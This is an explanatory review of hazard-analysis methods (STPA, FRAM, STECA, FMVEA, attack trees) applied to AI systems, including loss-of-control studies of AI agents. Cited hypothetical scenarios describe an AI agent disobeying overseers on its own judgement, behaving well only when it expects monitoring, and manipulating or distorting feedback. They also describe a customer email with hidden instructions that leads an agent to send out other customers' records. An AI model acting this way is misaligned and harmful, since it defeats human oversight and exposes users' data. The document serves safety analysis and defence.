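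The fourth step leaves the most to the analyst's skill. Researchers at MIT have introduced a new way to build the scenarios and report that it uncovered overlooked scenarios and causes in every project where people tried it, including projects at Google and Qualcomm. That is a good argument for the new procedure, but it also means that earlier work on those systems had missed things.

### Prompts for systems that contain AI

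An engineer who has analysed valves and brakes for twenty years may not think to ask whether a component could behave well only when someone is checking it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts to help engineers raise such questions. The prompts cover each element of the control loop in one simple arrangement, where people oversee a working system that contains an AI.

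| Element of the loop | What the prompts point to | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm: how the controller decides what to do | The AI works faster than its overseers, or the organisation depends on it | Managers know they should take the AI offline but won't, because the business relies on it |
| Process model: what the controller believes about the system | Unintended goals, misjudged capabilities, deception, changed conditions | Staff build safeguards for a weaker AI than the one they have deployed |
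| Actuator: how a command takes effect | The AI interferes with the way commands reach it | The AI makes a genuine operator look like an imposter and ignores the command |
| Sensor: how information comes back | The AI is hard to inspect, or distorts what it reports | Overseers receive partial or manipulated information |
| Controlled process: the system under control, including the AI | The AI has other goals, or ranks its goals in an unintended order | The AI follows commands only when they don't interfere with its goals |

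Safety engineers read the full version of the table from the hazard back to the AI characteristic behind it. Barrett and colleagues also suggest reading it from characteristic to hazard, which may suit AI regulators. They describe the table as preliminary and expect others to add to it.

In their hypothetical worked case, an intelligence agency has legal access to the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism, and an AI agent flags any conversation in which someone is planning a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Human overseers sample both flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with intelligence from other sources. They can adjust the agent's sensitivity, add or remove terms, update the agent, or take it out of operation.

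Barrett and colleagues find an unsafe control action of each type, such as taking an inadequate agent out of operation too late. They describe five scenarios that begin with the overseers, six that begin with the monitoring system, and others involving delayed updates and misleading feedback. In one, the overseers order the agent to flag every conversation that contains a certain term. The agent learns that this would swamp the human reviewers with false alarms, so it does not comply. The overseers see only disobedience and force the change through, which makes a missed threat more likely. In another, the agent has information about how the overseers choose which conversations to check. It behaves well on the ones it expects them to check and ignores their instructions on the rest.

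The second scenario is more useful because it suggests a specific remedy, which is to withhold the sampling method from the agent. Barrett and colleagues do not propose this remedy in the case, which sets out scenarios and their causes but not requirements. In one of their four unsafe control actions, the overseer reinstates an agent because they believe it is safe. This departs from the handbook, since Leveson and Thomas would count that belief as a cause. Barrett and colleagues found the framework straightforward to apply, which is to be expected because they designed it. They did not compare it with any other method, and they do not claim that it finds every hazard.

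The prompts do not yet cover systems with several AI agents, AI that modifies its own training or architecture, or systems with no single controller. They also exclude malicious people and, for the most part, the managers and regulators above the overseers. The framework does not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. The table lists unintended goals as something overseers may fail to notice and as a reason an AI may disregard commands, but the framework offers no way to correct those goals. The paper leaves open whether the framework would apply to an AI far more capable than people. If such a system proved impossible to control, the paper suggests the analysis could still be worth doing, because it might persuade the designers not to build it.

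### Software built around language models

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analyses a system much like the maintenance assistant. Schulker works at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The proposed system would answer planners' questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. The loss was a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard was a wrong answer from the system.

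The analysis listed 17 unsafe control actions. Some concern retrieval, such as failing to provide existing relevant records. Others concern the language model, such as giving a non-factual answer, or the people, such as failing to oversee the outputs. Schulker then compared the list with the kinds of metrics available for language models and found that some were irrelevant to the losses. The research literature offered little help in measuring cyber and information-security risks, although several of the 17 actions concerned them, including giving unauthorised people access. A developer who ran only the popular benchmarks would therefore have missed some important risks while collecting some irrelevant results.

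The list shows how easily STPA can slide back towards FMEA. "LLM does not provide response" has no context and would fit on any FMEA worksheet. Two entries concern the relevance of the retrieved records, but neither covers whether a record is current. Revision 3 is relevant to a question about isolating the pump, so an analyst at the plant who copied the list could still fail to consider whether that revision is current.

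Charnetzki (2025) drew partly on Schulker's work to write reusable hazard scenarios for language models that retrieve documents, including a poor-quality output that nobody detects, a user who cannot correct such an output, and a user who relies on the system too much or too little. All of these could happen at the plant, so the scenarios would give its analysts a useful starting point. The Software Engineering Institute (2026) now teaches STPA for AI systems in a public webcast. It has also tried STPA-Sec, the version for deliberate attacks, in a wargame. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the defenders had not anticipated 52 per cent of the attackers' 21 ideas.

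### Why supporters prefer it to FMEA

The main reason to analyse control is that analysts using STPA do not need to find a failure. The Moscow landing would be awkward to enter on an FMEA worksheet, because every row begins with something that fails to do its job. Fillingham, one of Barrett's co-authors, describes accidents of this kind as failures of the control structure. Analysts therefore spend their time on who decides what, and using what information, instead of on lists of parts. Their work changes even if, as an FMEA supporter could argue, this description only moves the word "failure" up a level.

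STPA suits language models, which have no labelled parts inside. The analyst needs to know what the model receives, what it can cause to happen, and who can overrule it. Human controllers go into the same diagram in the same way. At the plant, the analyst examines the supervisor's approval as closely as the assistant's draft, whereas the FMEA worksheet listed the supervisor only as an existing control.

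STPA can also begin before there is a design. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst can start with only one controller, one command and one controlled process. Rising and Leveson cite an estimate that engineers make 70 to 80 per cent of safety-related design decisions while a system is still a concept. At the plant, those decisions would include letting the assistant draft work orders and making a single supervisor responsible for catching its mistakes. Rising and Leveson concede that engineers can also apply FMEA early, to functions instead of parts, but say they seldom use it until late in development.

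Every STPA result can also be traced to a loss. If the engineering manager asks why the work-order system must consult the library, the analyst can trace the requirement back to H-1 and an injury. This traceability is also useful in a safety case. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which covers an AI developer's own coding agent, Mylius (2025) argues that developers cannot reach high assurance without finding hazards systematically. That is a reason to prefer STPA to brainstorming, but it is an equally good reason to use FMEA.

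Leveson and Thomas go further, claiming that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. Leveson (2024) says the cost was lower by orders of magnitude. These are large claims from the people who developed the method, and the case for STPA doesn't depend on them.

### The choice of boundary

Critics can fairly object that the analyst, by deciding where the system ends, also decides what the analysis will find. If the company that supplies the assistant does the STPA, it will probably draw the boundary around its own software, because that is what it controls. This leaves out the document controller and the upload routine. If the plant does the analysis, it will include both, and someone will ask how an old revision is removed from the index.

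The definition of a hazard offers some protection because it requires analysts to assume worst-case conditions outside the boundary. The supplier's team should therefore still consider an index full of outdated procedures. It would then require the assistant to check the status of whatever it retrieves. That is a reasonable result, but only if the team thinks of an outdated index as one of the worst cases.

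FMEA teams also have to choose a boundary, so this objection is no reason to prefer FMEA. Mistakes inside the diagram are less serious than they look. Leveson and Thomas point out that if an analyst labels a command as feedback, the later search for missing or late feedback will usually turn up the same scenarios. It is harder to recover a person or department left out of the diagram. To catch such omissions, the supplier and the plant can compare diagrams and look closely at any arrow that leaves one but does not arrive in the other.

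### No ranking by likelihood

STPA is a worst-case method. Analysts do not estimate how often the supervisor will approve a bad order, and they keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard already exists. The list can become long. Five controllers with three commands each produce 60 combinations when every command is checked against the four types of unsafe control action, and each combination may need several contexts. An engineering manager who has the budget for only three changes this year will need a way to choose among them.

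Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. This works when the losses differ greatly, as a death and a late delivery do. It hardly helps at the plant, because all four unsafe control actions in the table could end in an injury or a chemical release. It might be better to rank changes by how many scenarios each would address. The zero-pressure check would rank high because it works no matter why the valve is open.

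Supporters also answer that the missing numbers would be unreliable anyway. Rising and Leveson maintain that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard in a system that depends heavily on software, and they report that teams on real projects have wrongly dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. One of Leveson's lessons, as Dobbe lists them, is that there may be better ways to understand risk than probability. This is a strong reason not to drop a scenario because it seems unlikely, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do first, since the manager will have to choose an order anyway and will probably guess at likelihoods in private.

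### The model as a single box

In the plant's control structure, the language model is part of one box labelled "assistant". The analysis shows that a false label can reach the supervisor and what should stop it, but not why the model labelled Revision 3 as current. The diagram is therefore of very little use to a researcher who wants to correct the model itself. Barrett's prompts don't change this, because they name deception as a possible cause without explaining how a model comes to deceive.

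Supporters think engineers can often do without the explanation. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that AI is a component, and that people who talk about "AI safety" mistakenly treat it as a whole system (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). He advises, "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." Barrett and colleagues add that safety engineers have long worked with humans, who are also components they cannot see inside. They acknowledge that an AI may differ from a person in its speed and in the scale at which it could deceive. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) supports them with STPA case studies of a linear regression, a reinforcement-learning system and a generative model. It finds that the method carried over with a few adaptations, even though such models can be opaque.

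How well this answer works depends on whether anything outside the model can check its output. At the plant, the work-order system can check the output against the library's record of the current revision without knowing anything about the model's internals. The intelligence agency has no list of all the real bomb plots to compare with the agent's flags, only samples and whatever it hears from other sources. An analyst can write the requirement "overseers must detect when the agent withholds a flag", but there may be no known way to meet it. The analysis then shows where research on the model's internals is needed, though it can't replace that research.

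Harel (2026) argues that STPA still assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios, and the constraints to prevent them, during design. Leveson and Thomas do expect analysts to revisit their findings as the system changes. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review of every change, because organisations grow complacent when nothing has gone wrong for a while. But people have to notice a change before they can review it. For example, the control structure will look the same if the supervisor begins approving orders twenty at a time on busy mornings.

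## The case for studying gaps in responsibility and everyday drift

Some safety researchers think many accidents grow out of small adjustments in how people work, such as a supervisor approving work orders twenty at a time. The supervisor has not disobeyed anyone, nothing has broken, and no single approval looks unsafe. On almost every morning, all twenty orders are correct. These researchers therefore study how people actually do a job from day to day, and look for duties that everyone assumes somebody else is carrying out.

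### Accidents that build up through normal work

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He explains in *Accidents, Normal* that four failures combined there, and that staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. He argues that such combinations are rare but inevitable when the parts of a system interact in ways its designers cannot foresee and there is too little slack to stop one problem from causing the next.

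Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, put more weight on pressure. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes managers pushing work towards lower cost while workers look for the easiest way to do it. Together they move the work towards the limit of what is safe. Extra safeguards can hide this movement, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people in different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions about schedules, passenger numbers and docking. Each was trying to save money, and none could see how the decisions combined.

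The two theories do not cover the same accidents. Rasmussen cites Bhopal and Chernobyl as cases of drift under cost pressure, whereas Perrow says neither was a normal accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Supporters of high reliability theory, a rival to Perrow's, think that training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level can keep risky systems safe.

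The crash of an Alaska Airlines MD-83 in 2000 is a case of drift in maintenance. The plane crashed after the threads wore away on a nut in the mechanism that trims the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed insufficient lubrication. Contributing factors included the airline's longer interval between lubrications and the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of that change. Because a part failed, an FMEA could have included a row for it. But a longer interval can make an accurate occurrence rating wrong even if the worksheet stays the same. DEMM's *Extending maintenance intervals* summarises Sidney Dekker's theory of drift, in which each small step makes sense to the people who take it.

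### How FRAM describes a piece of work

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) lets analysts look for drift before an accident. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) assumes that success and failure both come from the everyday adjustments people make because instructions never cover everything. Variation in one activity is seldom large enough to cause an accident, but variations in several activities can coincide and amplify one another. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, after the physical effect by which small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher.

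A FRAM analysis has four steps. Analysts describe the activities, which Hollnagel calls functions, then how each one varies, then how the variations could combine, and finally what to do about them. They name each function with a verb, such as "to approve a work order", and describe it by up to six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | The supervisor's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A draft work order |
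| Output | The result | An approved or rejected order |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The control room has taken the pump out of service |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | The supervisor's time and knowledge of the pumps |
| Control | What regulates it | The plant's rules for checking orders |
| Time | When it must happen, or for how long | Before the day shift starts |

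Two functions are coupled when the output of one is also an aspect of the other. Every aspect must have a source and a destination, and Hollnagel's drawing software puts a red ring around any that lacks one. At the plant, the library's record of which revision is current would be ringed, because the document controller produces it but nobody who handles the work order receives it. A FRAM analyst would therefore find the same gap as the STPA team.

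The difference appears when the analyst considers variation. One coupling runs from the document controller to the assistant, which uses the search index as a resource. Suppose the document controller adds new revisions immediately but saves time by deleting old ones in a batch on Friday afternoons. The index is then clean on Monday but may be cluttered with old revisions by Thursday.

The assistant is also coupled to the supervisor, who approves its drafts. Drafts arrive one by one on a quiet day, but on a busy morning twenty arrive before seven o'clock. The supervisor, who hasn't found a mistake for months, then reads only the first few lines of each.

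Neither habit does much harm alone. A supervisor who reads every order carefully will probably remember the refit, and quick reading is fairly safe when the index is clean. But if a crew refits the pump on Wednesday, then on a busy Thursday the supervisor may approve Revision 3 and the technician may open a pump with a live supply line.

The plant could reduce the variation by deleting each old revision as soon as its replacement arrives. Rasmussen would also advise making the limit visible, for example by noting on the order that the procedure changed yesterday. The supervisor could then read quickly on most mornings and slow down on this one. Rasmussen warns that simply adding a safety margin often fails because people adapt to it and use it up.

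No written procedure mentions the Friday routine, so an analyst would learn about it only by watching the document controller or asking. For this reason Hollnagel wants analysts to model "work-as-done", the job as people do it, rather than "work-as-imagined", the job as managers and designers picture it.

Analysts also need to decide where the model stops. They put functions whose variation matters to the result in the foreground, and functions they assume stay constant during the activity in the background. Even a wrong instruction can be in the background, as long as it doesn't change while people are using it. If the analyst later decides that a background function does vary, it moves to the foreground and the model grows.

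FRAM has some official standing, since ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, published guidance on it in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024). Hollnagel says that FRAM, unlike other methods, contains no built-in model of how accidents happen. This overstates the case, because the idea that accidents emerge from everyday adjustments is itself such a model, and an analyst who starts with it will tend to find adjustments.

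### Checking a plan for missing owners

FRAM is most useful when there is work to observe. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is for an earlier stage, when a system exists only on paper. Fleming (2015) developed it from Leveson's STAMP model in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*. The analyst works from a concept of operations, a plain-language document that describes what a system is for, who takes part and how they will run it.

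Fleming and Leveson (2015) explain the procedure in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*. After naming the losses and hazards, the analyst reads the document passage by passage, asking who or what is acting and whether it serves as a controller, an actuator, a sensor or the process under control. The answers form a control structure. The analyst then checks whether someone is responsible for each safety constraint, whether that duty conflicts with the person's other goals, and whether every controller can act on the process and receive feedback from it. Where several controllers share a process, the analyst also asks who coordinates them.

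Fleming and Leveson's example is a US plan in which aircraft would follow precise paths through space and time. Air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft apart and on their paths. Fleming and Leveson noticed that a controller could direct an aircraft back to its path when another aircraft was in the way, so they required separation to take priority in every procedure and display. They also noticed that a flight might receive different paths from air traffic control and its airline's operations centre, and suggested that the centre stop negotiating paths for active flights. An earlier, conventional analysis of the same plan had given the cause of one hazard as "human error", which was of little use to a designer.

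Suppose the plant's plan for the maintenance assistant includes the sentence "The index will contain only current procedures." An analyst using STECA would ask who removes outdated procedures, how that person learns of a new revision, and who has the final say if the document controller and the supplier both edit the index. The plant could answer these questions before buying any software.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

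*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STECA, STPA and FRAM to the same system, a generic AI developer whose own engineers use an AI agent to write code. The paper defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. It assumes that the company already has security controls, monitoring, human code review, restricted environments for agents and incident reporting, and examines what could still go wrong.

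AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from developers' safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, and from laws already in force. Their STECA model has 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, a process and a feedback channel. Using it, they found about 50 points on which the published material was incomplete or inconsistent.

Four of the 21 control actions had no named owner:

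- keeping the policy on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The public documents describe enforcement in detail, including access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests and restricted environments, but not who writes the rules being enforced. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they could approve a hundred changes that each relax the rules slightly without noticing how much the rules had loosened overall.

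Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance in authority. An executive safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete, but the documents name no counterpart who can narrow its use. However, their own table also gives the officer "scaling decisions", which include restricting the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that nobody is explicitly responsible for pulling back a model already in use when confidence in it drops. The table also shows no feedback reaching the officer about either kind of decision.

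An owner may exist inside a company without appearing in its public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. If somebody already holds the role, the developer could close most of these gaps by naming it. If nobody does, the problem is more serious than an omission in a document.

The STPA covered three controllers: a safety and security team, the software engineers, and the agent. In one unsafe control action, the safety team correctly orders the agent to stop, but only after the agent has produced harmful output. The team might have recognised the danger in time but had to wait for approval, or the warning might have been stuck in a queue.

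In the concept of operations, people review a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent's interaction ends. If a harmful change entered the codebase after ten minutes, stopping the agent at minute 30 would leave the change in place. Carlucci and colleagues would require the company to slow the agent down, or hold back its output, until oversight catches up. Their finding of a late command is unsurprising because "too late" is one of STPA's standard prompts, but the requirement is still useful because a developer can check it by comparing two measured times.

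### Four ways for working safeguards to weaken

Carlucci and colleagues included four foreground functions in their FRAM analysis: the developer's work with the agent, the agent's coding, the review and integration of changes, and monitoring. They treated infrastructure and policy as background. They then asked what would happen if several functions performed at the barely acceptable end of their normal range at the same time, and described four patterns.

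In correlated drift, many controls weaken together for the same reasons. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, while the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster and the same growing trust in the agent. In a hypothetical system with four independent safeguards that each miss one problem in ten, one problem in 10,000 gets past them all. If each safeguard becomes twice as likely to miss a problem, 16 in 10,000 get through. The basic model holds policy constant, so Carlucci and colleagues had to move policy from the background to the foreground to describe this pattern.

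Model replacement works faster. The company upgrades the agent overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. The plant would have the same problem if it changed the maintenance assistant's language model and the supervisor kept looking for the old model's typical mistakes.

Codebase saturation is a slow loop in which the agent writes code, reviewers accept it, and the agent reads that code as context for its next task. After some months, much of the code, tests and documentation reflects the agent's judgement, including any consistent bias it has. The tests that should catch the bias may then share it. The plant's repair records could develop the same problem if the assistant drafted most of them and later used them as sources.

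The last pattern concerns the explanation accompanying the agent's code. A reviewer who reads it first may look for confirmation that the code does what the agent describes, instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Showing reviewers the code before the explanation would be an easy precaution.

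STPA, like FRAM, pointed towards drift. Its scenarios in the same study include overseers who trust the agent too much, assume that someone else is watching, or have grown used to warnings that proved harmless. FRAM also shows how these problems are connected. A policy that shapes four activities at once can weaken all four, and an analyst who examines unsafe control actions one by one may miss that.

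### Records that would test the patterns

Carlucci and colleagues worked out these patterns from how the functions depend on one another and did not observe any of them in a real company. Developers could look for them in their own operating records. In the table below, most of the measures for correlated drift come from Carlucci and colleagues, and the tests for the other patterns are illustrative.

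| Pattern | Records to collect | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Number and age of permission exceptions; agent-written changes per reviewer; quality of a sample of reviews; time from alert to intervention | Several measures get worse together over months | Exceptions expire on time and review quality holds as volume grows |
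| Model replacement | Dates of model changes and monitor recalibrations; the monitor's results on a fixed set of known cases from each model | Results drop after a model change and recover after recalibration | Results stay level |
| Codebase saturation | Who wrote each test; how many deliberately planted bugs it catches | Tests written by the agent miss more bugs of the kind the agent tends to make | Both groups of tests catch about as many |
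| Anchored review | Reviews of the same faulty changes with and without the agent's explanation | Reviewers find fewer faults when they read the explanation first | Reviewers find as many either way |

Even good records could mislead. Perrow complains that after an accident, investigators blame whatever conditions they find at the plant and never visit plants with the same conditions and no accident. The same mistake is easy to make with drift, since almost any organisation has old exceptions and hurried reviews. A developer should compare teams whose exceptions pile up with teams whose exceptions don't, to see whether more faults get through in the first group. Simulations cannot replace this comparison. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer model that reproduces the drift Rasmussen described, which shows that his account is coherent but not how often real organisations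 behave that way.

### How far the study can be trusted

FRAM is meant for analyzing work-as-done, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which show work-as-imagined, so they could not have found anything like the document controller's Friday routine. They acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards, and they present their results as one defensible application of each method.

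They also used language models to suggest couplings and candidate patterns, and to generate about 250 STPA loss scenarios, which they checked. They warn that this help may have affected which possibilities they considered. They discarded two of their early FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management. Their willingness to reject ideas the method produced is reassuring, although they relied on judgement rather than data to do so.

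A coding agent is hard to model in FRAM because Hollnagel's method normally treats technology as predictable and people as variable, while the agent varies as much as a person does and works at a machine's speed. Carlucci and colleagues set the usual assumption aside and suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for such functions. The diagram also shows little of what happens inside each activity, a limitation that a paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) noted after using FRAM to describe software code review.

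More basically, FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires hidden aims, so all of them can occur with a well-behaved agent. But FRAM does not account for an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to the monitoring, or for a human attacker. Both would choose when to act, whereas in a FRAM model weak moments coincide by accident.

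## The case for treating cyberattack as a loss of control

An attacker can create the conditions for a failure instead of waiting for them to arise. Someone who wants the plant's supervisor to approve a dangerous work order could put Revision 3 back in the search index on the busiest morning of the week.

Security analysts prepare for attackers in two ways. The more familiar way is to start from threats and assets. Analysts list who might attack, what the attackers want and which techniques they know, then check whether each technique would work. The other way is to start from the losses the organisation must prevent and treat an attack as one more reason a controller might give an unsafe command.

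### Starting from threats

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a foundation for software security, publishes similar lists for language models and agents. An analyst at the plant could go through a catalogue and ask whether each technique would work against the maintenance assistant. An entry on tampering with stored documents would lead the analyst to check the search index, even if nobody at the plant had thought of such an attack. The best argument for threat lists is that they let defenders learn from what has gone wrong elsewhere.

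Developers can draw on a large record of past flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 security advisories, which are published notices of flaws, by ten layers of the software and seven attack techniques. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer, browse the web and send messages. The paper also adds a stage called context manipulation to the usual sequence of an intrusion, because an attacker can now interfere with what the language model reads. A team would not think of all 470 flaws by studying a diagram of the system, but a developer who reads all the advisories still has to work out which flaws could hurt their own business.

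*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses attack trees to make that connection. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks a harmful outcome into the steps needed to bring it about. The outcome is at the top, followed by the objectives an attacker must achieve, the general techniques for achieving them, and the specific routes through the system.

Their example is a hypothetical developer who runs an online booking business alone and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails and query the live database. They draw a data flow diagram, which shows where information travels and where it crosses between trusted and untrusted parts of the system. From this they list seven assets, and the owner rates how badly the business would suffer if each one lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This produces nine harmful outcomes, eight of them high-impact. They consider four sources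 of harm: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents.

In the main example, a customer sends a support email with hidden instructions that direct the agent to send out other customers' records. The customer has two objectives, to manipulate the model and to get the data out. Analysts rate the likelihood of every route as low, moderate or high, and combine the ratings as follows:

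likelihood of the outcome = minimum over objectives of (maximum over routes to that objective)

They take the maximum because an attacker will choose the easiest route, and the minimum because the attack fails unless every objective succeeds. They then combine the likelihood with the impact to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

| Outcome | Default risk | Controls | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
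| A customer obtains other customers' records | 9 | Cut off the agent's commands from the network | 9 |
| The same | 9 | Also restrict whom the agent can email, and clean its replies | 3 |
| An attacker overloads the booking database | 9 | Limit database queries | 3 |
| The agent corrupts booking records, with no attacker | 6 | Give the agent read-only access to the database | 3 |

The first two rows show how the tree can reveal a gap that a developer with only a checklist might miss. Isolating the agent's commands does not stop data from leaving, because the agent's messaging tool runs outside the isolated environment. The objective of manipulating the model stays at "high" throughout because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that developers should mainly limit what a manipulated agent can do, since nobody can reliably prevent the manipulation.

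The last row has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves out the word "unpaid" when it writes the database command, so it also cancels paid bookings and triggers refunds. Including this case is sensible, but the score of 6 looks too high. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental corruption of the database as moderate in their table of impacts, but they give each outcome the highest rating from any source, so the accident gets the rating for a deliberate attack. With a moderate impact, their own matrix would give a 4. Read-only access would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked, so the developer would have to make such changes personally.

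MATRA starts from harm to the business and uses the catalogues later, so threat-based analysis doesn't have to be a blind search through attack lists. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is only as complete as the catalogues and the analyst's knowledge, and that the scoring may understate the risk when several moderate routes interact. Another limit is that the tree includes the agent's access to the live database but not the developer's decision to grant it. In a company with more than one employee, an analyst would want to know who made that decision and who could reverse it.

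### Adding attackers to FMEA

FMEA teams can also include attackers without changing much of their worksheet. *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, 2014) introduced failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which matches most of the traditional entries with a security equivalent. The plant examples below are illustrative.

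| FMEA | FMVEA | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | Vulnerability: a weakness that someone could exploit | Former contractors' accounts can still edit the index |
| Random event that triggers the failure | Threat agent: the person who exploits it | A contractor with a grudge |
| Failure mode | Threat mode: the way they exploit it | The contractor puts Revision 3 back |
| Failure effect | Threat effect | The assistant drafts a dangerous work order |
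| Frequency | Attack probability | 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 |

The threat modes come from a standard list of six: pretending to be someone else, tampering with data, denying responsibility for an action, disclosing information, blocking a service, and gaining extra privileges. They act as prompts, like "too early" or "fail to stop" in an ordinary FMEA.

The attack probability is the sum of four ratings from 1 to 3. Two describe the attacker (motivation and capabilities), and two describe the system (how easily someone can reach it, and how familiar its technology is to outsiders). The contractor scores 3 for motivation, 1 for hacking skill, 2 for a private network and 2 for commercially available software. The total runs from 4 to 12 and isn't a probability in the mathematical sense. Schmittner and colleagues say it must be calibrated before a team can compare it with the frequency of ordinary failures.

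They tried the method on an industrial stand for testing engines. In one attack, the attacker impersonates a measuring device and sends false readings, which they rate as critical. In another, the attacker intercepts changes to the device's settings, which they rate as catastrophic because measuring devices with conflicting settings could destroy the engine and the stand.

A third row shows the method's main weakness. An attacker who impersonates the device could capture a user's login details. Schmittner and colleagues rate this as insignificant because it does no immediate harm to the equipment, though they note that the attacker could use the details for further attacks. Since each row covers a single cause, the worksheet separates the theft of login details from their later use. They acknowledge that FMVEA may overlook multi-stage attacks, and suggest combining it with attack trees.

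### Starting from losses

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, the version of STPA for deliberate attacks. Young and Leveson argue that a threat can cause a loss only if the system is already in a vulnerable state, so analysts should study the structure that allowed that state to arise. Designers can change this structure but have little influence over who attacks.

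The first three steps of STPA hardly change, although the losses may now include stolen information. The main difference is in the fourth step, where analysts look for deliberate as well as accidental causes of each unsafe control action.

At the plant, one unsafe control action is the supervisor approving an order that closes only one of a pump's two inlet valves. The accidental cause was an upload routine that left Revision 3 in the index, but an intruder could cause the same action deliberately by putting Revision 3 back. The earlier requirement that the work-order system show the supervisor the revision status directly from the library addresses both causes.

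But an intruder who knows about this check will also try to change the library's record. If one account can edit both the index and the library, the intruder can mark Revision 3 as current in both, and the order will pass. An accident would rarely corrupt two records so that they still agree. The plant therefore needs separate permissions for the index and the library, and the document controller should receive an alert whenever someone changes a procedure's status. A mechanical pressure gauge on the pump would still protect the technician, because nobody can alter it over the network.

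Leveson (2020) would go further and define safety and security together, which would widen security beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. This makes sense for the plant, where an open pump is equally dangerous whatever the cause. But analysts may then stop thinking about the attacker. In the conference talk *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, Harguess (2025) gave three examples of unsafe control actions in an AI system that advises people on decisions: outputs that skip validation, late feedback, and a badly designed interface that erodes the operator's trust. All three could happen without an attacker. They are worth fixing, but a security team would learn little from them about what an attacker would try.

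*A STORM-AI Primer with an Operationally Representative Example* (Chin, Clark and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA-Sec with a computer program that checks mathematical proofs, and applies the result to a fictitious combat aircraft. The researchers turn a commander's intentions into successively more detailed models and formally verify all the security properties. This gives much stronger assurance than an analyst's review, but a proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, so a loss that the analysts forget in the first step goes unchecked.

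### Designing an AI data centre

The approach can have its largest effect before the design is settled. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) used STPA to plan an AI data centre that could withstand attackers backed by a national government. Comer works at RAND, a US research organisation, and Young co-invented STPA-Sec. They distinguish strategy, which starts from goals and losses and guides the design itself, from tactics, in which engineers start from threats, assess an existing design and add technical controls.

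They began with a generic data centre, removed every step and feature it could do without, and then defined how each remaining controller should behave. This led to five decisions:

- The centre tolerates delays and need not be available all the time.
- Its software is fixed, and it has no network connection.
- Its design is custom-made for one purpose.
- Only restricted physical goods may enter.
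- Very few people work on site.

Each decision rules out many attacks at once, including some that nobody has invented yet. Without a network connection, for example, no attacker can break in over the internet. But such a centre could not run a public chatbot, so the design would suit only work that can wait. A company that needs a live service would have to keep the connection and defend it, so it would need threat lists again.

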